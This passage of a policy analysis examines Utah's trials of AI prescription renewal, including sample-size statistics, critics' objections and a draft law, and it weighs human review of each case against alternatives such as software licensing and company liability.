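| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

No serious harm among 250 patients would rule out a disastrous rate of harm, but the system could still be dangerous. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 renewals would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm. With one case of serious harm among those 30,000, only rates above about 1.6 in 10,000 could be ruled out.

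The calculation also assumes that someone notices and reports every harm. If patients and doctors reported only one in ten, 30,000 cases without a report would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. In the first phase, a doctor can also stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, so a clean record is evidence about the AI system and the doctor together.

An overall rate can hide a problem with one drug. With 1,250 patients and about 190 drugs, the first two phases would average fewer than seven patients per drug if each patient renewed one. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drugs, which would give much better evidence about the riskier classes, but the signed agreement requires review of only the first 250 patients in total.

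Sampling in the third phase finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. If Doctronic processed 10,000 renewals a month and 10 were seriously wrong, a 5 percent sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample about 65 percent. The reviewer would still have to spot the mistake. But if the error rate rose to 5 percent after a software update, a 5 percent sample of 500 renewals would contain about 25 errors, and even a reviewer who missed many of them should notice that something had changed.

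### Why agreement is not a good outcome

The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI system had gathered. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings or notes from a hospital stay. Suppose a blood test last month showed that a patient's kidneys were failing, which can make the diabetes drug metformin unsafe, and the patient doesn't mention it. If the AI system renews the metformin and the reviewer agrees, the case counts as a success even though the renewal may be unsafe.

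The state argues that ordinary renewals often rely on no better information. In its May memo, it notes that doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs based on the pharmacy's own records. However, it concedes that a full medical record matters most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's trial treats.

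The Office recommended that Doctronic offer patients a choice between retrieving their records and having a free video appointment, and that it note why anyone declines both. The Office chose not to require either, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. These patients may have no recent record to retrieve, and refusing them a renewal could leave them without their medicine.

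A cautious decision can therefore do harm too. The memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them.

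To learn whether patients benefit, researchers would have to follow them for months and count missed doses, cases of uncontrolled blood pressure and hospital stays. They would also need a comparison group, because people who sign up for an AI renewal may differ from those who don't. The Office acknowledged early in the trial that it had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

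Mello's assessment also describes a possible harm that agreement rates would not measure. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A patient whose blood pressure prescription renews automatically may get every tablet on time but miss a check-up at which a doctor would have found another problem.

### The medical board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer, speaking only for himself, that officials had essentially told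 members they had no say.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Their main argument was that the trial already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. This answers the board's worry about the first phase, but the board was more worried about what happens once the physician stops reviewing each refill.

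The board overstated its case in one respect. If covering doctors approve refills in queues, a clinician does not carefully reassess the patient every time. But the dispute over individual drugs supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier. Clinical experts had already removed several risky drugs from the list before launch. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards then publicly raised concerns about some that remained, and in May the Office proposed several changes:

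- Removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.
- Asking about bleeding before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, with a doctor's visit after about 90 days.
- Requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

The last change is awkward for the state because the same memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The board members had found real gaps, whatever financial interest they had in refills.

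Two national critics objected to removing the doctor on this evidence. One of them, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups worse than others. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, which is a reason to distrust agreement rates but equally a reason to doubt the physician review that the College wants to keep.

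In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman questioned Utah's authority to run the trial, arguing that the software meets the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the question may stay open until someone sues or Congress acts.

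Bressman also objects that companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and promise to study performance after launch. He would prefer common national standards and some form of licence for the software. Doctronic's application, for example, relied mainly on a study, co-written by both its founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of the visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas the difficulty in renewing a prescription is noticing that an old treatment is no longer right.

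An outside security test also found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the Office considers serious harm to typical users unlikely.

Relations between the board and the state have since improved. Members discussed a working group with the AI office at a June meeting, and staff asked for volunteers, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Jim Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had asked how to do this before asking whether it should. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The office also has an advisory group that includes clinicians, researchers and Mello, and it has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

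### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah has used the same design, with some changes, in later trials. Legion Health's AI system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health's system is the first in the state to issue new prescriptions, which it chooses from a short list of topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month.

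| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | New acne prescriptions |
| A doctor approves in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
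| Highest plausible rate of serious harm if the first two stages see none | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Before Legion's doctors can reduce their oversight, they must agree with the AI system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must report but sets no minimums, and its early results, whether 91 or 97 percent, would have missed Legion's first threshold.

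Setting the threshold in advance stops a company and a regulator from deciding later that any result was good enough. But 250 cases are too few to show precisely whether a system meets it. A system with four disagreements in 250 cases could have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6 percent. The threshold also gives Legion a reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree with its system, so their independence matters more than in Doctronic's trial.

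Legion's system is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These rules target the most dangerous situations but depend on the patient answering honestly. A patient who wants to avoid a difficult conversation, or fears losing the drug, may deny having suicidal thoughts.

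Nolla's task is harder in one way, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, but the state requires fewer reviewed cases. This is defensible if the worst likely result is irritated skin or a few wasted months, but harder to defend if the system could mistake a more serious condition for acne. Reviewing five hundred patients' cases would probably reveal a common mistake of that kind, but those patients could easily include no one with a rare disease that resembles acne.

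Utah seems to have learned from the argument over Doctronic's terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its system's output, and the Office reviews Nolla's terms before launch. Nolla must also share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. Its 12-month period begins when patients can use the service, whereas Doctronic's began at signing, more than two months before launch.

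Utah's wider programme now also includes outside evaluation and new trials that extend to physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### From a trial to a law

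In November 2026, the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for a permanent law, which the legislature could consider in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts medical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

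Doctronic's first phase seems to fall in the assistive class and its second in the directive class. The third looks autonomous, since most renewals would get no review. A company that described all three phases as physician oversight would therefore have to say which kind it meant. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims.

The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. Signing a batch of renewals without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with insurance denials, would presumably not meet this definition. But a doctor who opened every file might meet it even after missing two-thirds of the errors.

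## When is a reviewer on every case worth the cost, and what could replace one?

Utah's draft law defines meaningful review but does not specify when review is worthwhile. A short calculation can weigh the errors a reviewer catches against the errors they introduce, the cost of their time, and the loss to people who give up on the service because of the review.

### A break-even rule

The calculation compares two versions of the same AI service, one in which a professional approves every output and one in which nobody does. Suppose a service that never made mistakes would be worth *G* more to each user than whatever they would do without it. The AI system makes a mistake with probability *e*, and each mistake does harm worth *H* on average. Without a reviewer, the service is therefore worth *G* − *eH* per person.

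A reviewer with a catch rate of *c* reduces the expected harm from *eH* to *e*(1 − *c*)*H*. The reviewer also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs, which does harm worth *F* each time, and costs *R* per case. A share *s* of the people who would have used the service now give up and use their fallback. Review is worth having if

(1 − *s*)[*G* − *e*(1 − *c*)*H* − (1 − *e*)*fF* − *R*] > *G* − *eH*

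which rearranges to

(1 − *s*)[*ecH* − (1 − *e*)*fF* − *R*] > *s*(*G* − *eH*).

The left side is the gain to people who stay, and the right side is the loss to people who leave. The table gives invented example figures and, for each, the value at which review would break even if the others were unchanged.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | AI system's error rate | 2% | About 2.3% |
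| *c* | Reviewer's catch rate | 50% | About 59% |
| *H* | Average harm per error | $2,000 | About $2,290 |
| *f* | Share of correct outputs wrongly overridden | 3% | None |
| *F* | Harm per wrongful override | $100 | None |
| *R* | Cost of reviewing a case | $15 | About $11.50 |
| *s* | Share of people who give up | 10% | About 4% |
| *G* | Value of an error-free service over the fallback | $90 | About $59 |

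For each person who stays, the reviewer prevents $20 of harm, causes about $3 of harm by overriding correct outputs, and costs $15, which leaves a gain of about $2. Each person who leaves loses a service worth $50. Among 1,000 people, the 900 who stay gain about $1,850 in total and the 100 who leave lose $5,000, so review makes the group worse off by about $3 a person. Even if the reviewer never overrode a correct output, the group would still be slightly worse off.

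The best arrangement changes as errors become more harmful. With the other figures unchanged:

- Below about $2,290 per error, the service does more good without a reviewer.
- Between $2,290 and $4,500, the service helps people either way but does more good with a reviewer.
- Between $4,500 and about $7,200, it is worse than the fallback without a reviewer and better with one.
- Above $7,200, it is worse than the fallback even with a reviewer, so nobody should offer it until the AI system improves.

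The example also assumes a high catch rate. Doctors in Biro's experiment caught only about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. At that rate, review would prevent about $13 of harm per case, which is less than the reviewer's fee. The average error would have to do about $3,140 of harm for review to break even.

The help a person would get without the AI tool matters as much as the reviewer. Thomson Reuters argues that most people with a legal problem are choosing between an AI tool and no help at all, which would make *G* large. *G* is smaller for someone who would otherwise see a good doctor the same week.

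As AI systems improve, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch. In their *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and his co-authors reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Even if Wachter is right, such care may be worth having for a patient who would otherwise get none.

John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. An error there could kill, so the rule would also favour a physician unless the AI system almost never made errors. The rule gives much less support to the physicians in a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, none of whom thought AI should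 manage even routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses an average catch rate, so it can overstate the benefit of review if the reviewer tends to make the same serious mistakes as the AI system. Suppose the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Eighteen cause $500 of harm each and two cause $15,500 each, for an average of $2,000. A reviewer who catches ten of the minor errors and no others has a catch rate of 50 percent but prevents $5,000 of harm instead of the $20,000 that the rule assumes. A second AI system could check the output for much less than $15, but it might miss the same errors if it learned from similar data.

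The rule doesn't count the harm prevented when a reviewer reports a repeated error and the developer corrects it for every user.

The rule also assumes a fixed catch rate, but reviewers who rely on AI may lose their skill or never acquire it. A drop from 59 to 50 percent would turn a break-even review into a $3 loss. However, if clinics stop employing reviewers, fewer people will know how to do the work when the AI system fails.

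Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses without accounting for who bears them. The clinic may pay for the review while the patient suffers the error. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The specialist can accept the tool's output, which could lead to unnecessary care, or override it, which means extra work to justify skipping a biopsy and responsibility if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that the clinician in the loop takes on responsibility for safety that should lie with the developer. The people who give up on a reviewed service are also likely to be those with the least money, so a dollar of loss may hurt them more.

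### Six alternatives

A state that wants protection without a reviewer on every case can try to change the other terms in the rule.

| Alternative | How it changes the calculation | Closest trial so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refer risky cases and sample the rest | Reduces *R* and *s*, and gives reviewers cases with a higher *e* | Utah's prescribing trials |
| License the software | Limits *e* before launch, and reduces *R* and *s* as supervision eases | Utah, in part |
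| Create a federal licensing office | Sets one limit on *e* for the whole country | None |
| Authorise a firm with named professionals | Allows a lower *R* and makes the firm answer for *H* | Garfield in England |
| Protect only the professional title | Removes the compulsory *R* and the resulting *s* | Legal advice in England, legal software in Texas |
| Make the company liable and insured | Makes the company pay *H*, which gives it a reason to reduce *e* | The maker of the AI eye test |

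### Referral and sampling

Suppose software can flag 20 percent of the cases in the example, and those cases contain 80 percent of the errors. The error rate among flagged cases is then 8 percent, so each review prevents an average of $80 of harm and costs about $18 in fees and wrongful overrides. Among the remaining cases the error rate is 0.5 percent, and a $15 review would prevent only $5 of harm. Referring only the flagged cases to a reviewer lowers the average fee to $3 a person. If that fee drives away 2 percent of users, referral is about $11 a person better than no review.

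This works only if the software can tell which cases are risky, which chatbots' confidence ratings failed to do for psychiatric emergencies.

LawFairy, a law firm in England, uses a different kind of referral. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in February 2026 to analyse people's eligibility for visas and citizenship. Its software applies fixed immigration rules and refers cases to a human if they require a judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, warns that such a system may fail to recognise an exception that its rules don't cover. The case would then not be referred to a human.

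Random sampling is a partial remedy, because it includes cases that the software classifies as safe. Reviewing 5 percent of cases at $15 each costs an average of 75 cents a person. Sampling does little for someone already harmed by an unreviewed renewal, but the developer can use the results to learn which kinds of case to refer in future. Utah's trials combine referral with sampling, though Doctronic's trial had not reached the sampling stage by July.

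### Licensing the software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing medical AI much as states license nurse practitioners. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would first pass a technical exam, then work under supervision at an accredited health system, in the equivalent of a medical residency. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could set narrower limits.

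The system would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put the system on probation, revoke its licence or order the developer to fix it, and would keep a public record of these actions. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the licence was restricted or the work was high-risk. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

Licensing suits software better than people in one respect, because an examiner can give an AI system 10,000 test cases, including rare emergencies, and estimate its error rate directly. No doctor could sit an exam that long, so a medical licence relies on a small sample of questions and years of training. The cost of testing software doesn't rise with each new patient, as the cost of paying a reviewer does.

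But a good exam score does not guarantee good results with patients. In the Oxford trial, the models did far better when given complete descriptions than in conversation with members of the public. A period of supervised work could reveal this problem if the supervisors followed patients' outcomes. Measuring only how often doctors agreed with the system would have the same weakness as Utah's early results.

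Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and question whether licensing boards could develop the necessary expertise. They also expect that a central body would still have to assess a system's dangers before anyone used it. Utah has tried supervised stages and a limited scope, but not a standard exam or a licensing board for software.

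### A federal office for clinical AI

Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed such a central body in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states.

Bergman gave the example of an AI system for a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a one- or two-year licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe without a clinician,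 and it would hand serious cases to a human.

Bergman argues that only AI systems that handle some care with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. AI that assists doctors lets each of them see more patients, but the number of doctors still limits the total. In the rule's terms, a reviewer on every case turns people away through waiting times as well as price.

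A single federal standard would spare developers 50 separate applications. National Law Review's *Can AI Replace Lawyers?* similarly describes separate approvals in every jurisdiction as a formidable barrier for legal software. But a mistake in the federal standard would affect every state, and states would lose the power to require a higher level of competence. Bergman would leave states in charge of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement, so a cautious state could still restrict a certified system.

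National certification also can't show that a system works in a particular clinic. Bergman wants health systems to test AI on their own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over. The office can't be tried nationwide until Congress creates it.

Some groups want states to act first. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a new class of health care provider, with its own advisory board and state-funded payment. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would set different rules for AI that informs and AI that acts alone, and for preventive care and critical conditions.

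### How AI companies could capture a software licence

A licence for software could protect large AI companies the way older licences protect professions. Suppose the exams, supervised trials and fees cost a developer $5 million a year. That adds $1 per case for a company that handles 5 million cases a year and $100 for one that handles 50,000. A nonprofit such as Upsolve could not afford the licence, even if its software were just as safe. Lovén lists such regulatory barriers among the reasons AI markets tend towards concentration.

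Companies that already hold licences would also benefit from a standard slightly above what their competitors can meet, as owners of good cars would in Akerlof's market. They would have the money and technical staff to influence the tests. Bressman said in the Penn LDI interview that states should set clear standards instead of letting developers set the terms.

The Cicero Institute's bill states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". This principle would be useful if it also covered AI companies, which would become incumbents once they held licences. More practical safeguards include fees proportional to revenue and secret test cases that the regulator writes without the companies' help.

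The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has suggested making regulators compete. As Curl and colleagues explain, the government would set targets, such as an acceptable quality of dispute resolution, and license private regulators that meet them. Legal service providers would then choose among these regulators. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper ways to meet the targets, but also a reason to attract providers by being lenient. Daniel Schwarcz has warned of such a race to the bottom in insurance regulation.

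### Garfield and its named solicitors

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority has licensed a firm, Garfield.Law, rather than its software. The firm must have named solicitors who answer for the system's output, and it must satisfy the regulator that it carries insurance, keeps clients' information confidential and guards against conflicts of interest.

Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then write to the debtor, file a claim and prepare trial documents, but the client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, which rules out the invented precedents that have embarrassed other lawyers.

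The AI law firm Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, £7.50 pays for three minutes of it. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, planned to check every document at first and later check only a sample, chosen according to risk.

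Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that in just over a year, Garfield's clients started more than 600 claims and the firm recovered or resolved more than £500,000. Its first court win was for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it at a three-hour hearing. Young said the consultant could not have afforded lawyers to do all the work.

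These results show that the service can help people, but not how often it makes mistakes or how it would perform without review. In April 2026, Young told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents written with a language model before Garfield issued them. He also said that lawyers rarely changed anything, so the human might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right if the documents are almost always correct, but lawyers would also change little if they had stopped noticing errors. Planting errors in some documents to see whether lawyers catch them would help distinguish between these explanations.

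Garfield's mistakes can also harm debtors, who don't approve the documents. A client who has forgotten a payment, or who hopes the debtor has forgotten it, may approve a claim that is too large. Young argues that debtors benefit from receiving properly presented claims, and they can still defend themselves in court.

Authorising a firm works only if the regulator supervises it well. The Legal Services Board found, as Curl and colleagues note, that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023. Lund doubts whether existing complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement.

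### Protecting the title but not the work

In a 2023 article reprinted in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *2024 Unauthorized Practice of Law Seminar*, Joseph Avery, Patricia Sánchez Abril and Alissa del Riego propose that bar associations control only who may use the titles "lawyer" and "attorney". Other people and AI systems could do most legal work, including giving advice and drafting documents, but could not represent clients in court. Clients could sue for negligent work, and a provider could not use its terms of service to escape liability where a lawyer could not.

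Nobody would have to pay for a reviewer, so none of the users in the example would leave because of the cost. People who wanted a lawyer could still hire one, and could tell from the title who had qualified. Avery and colleagues draw the line at court because it is easy to define and cross-examination and persuasion depend on human contact.

The proposal relies on clients to notice bad work and sue over it. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that providers who aren't lawyers are less likely to carry malpractice insurance, and that a lawsuit usually requires a costly expert witness. A family may discover a mistake in a will only after the company that sold it has closed. The proposal's line between work in court and work outside it is clear, but it doesn't separate serious mistakes from harmless ones.

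Avery and colleagues compare their proposal to the freedom to hire a doula, who supports a woman through pregnancy and birth and needs no licence. The comparison is weak because doulas mainly give support and do not replace the doctor or midwife. Midwives are a closer comparison, and licensing them reduced deaths.

England also drew its line between open and reserved legal work without carefully judging risk. Nelson quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who called the six reserved activities "historical anachronisms" that often resulted from political bargaining. In the 2011 test of English wills, those written by unlicensed companies failed about as often as those written by solicitors. This supports letting others write wills, but also shows that an open market does not guarantee good ones. Texas's exemption for legal software does not require companies to measure their error rates.

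In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) proposes keeping the rules on unauthorized practice for people who represent others in court and regulating software by its risk of harm. This approach could fill the main gap in Avery's plan if a regulator tested programs for wills or immigration before anyone relied on them.

### Direct liability and compulsory insurance

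A state could also let a company run its AI system without a reviewer if the company accepts liability and buys insurance. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises an opinion piece which argues that it is better to put duties on the organisations that develop and deploy AI than to license algorithms. Those organisations would have to test accuracy, disclose limitations, keep records, arrange human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm.

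If a company paid for all the harm in the example, halving its error rate to 1 percent would save it $20 a user. With a million users, it could spend up to $20 million on better software, referral or reviewers, whichever worked best. An insurer would also have reason to inspect the system and charge more for a dangerous one. The maker of the AI eye test already works on these terms, but its service is much narrower than a medical chatbot's.

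The company's incentive to reduce errors nearly disappears if injured people don't file claims. If only 2 percent of them did, as with negligent injuries in New York hospitals, halving the error rate would save the company $400,000 instead of $20 million. Compulsory insurance ensures a successful claimant gets paid, but does not help someone who never learns the advice was wrong. A state could require companies to check a sample of users' outcomes and compensate anyone harmed, without waiting for a lawsuit.

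Full compensation would also raise the price. In the example, it would cost about $40 a user, compared with $15 for the reviewer. The higher price could drive away people who would have been better off taking the risk. The company would then have a strong reason to reduce that cost by making fewer errors.

Insurers can usually count on only a few customers making a mistake at once, but a faulty software update can harm thousands of people on the same day. If 30,000 users each lost $2,000, the company would owe $60 million. The £2 million minimum cover for English law firms would run out after 1,000 losses of £2,000 if the insurer treated them as a single claim. An AI company's minimum cover should therefore rise with the number of people its system serves.
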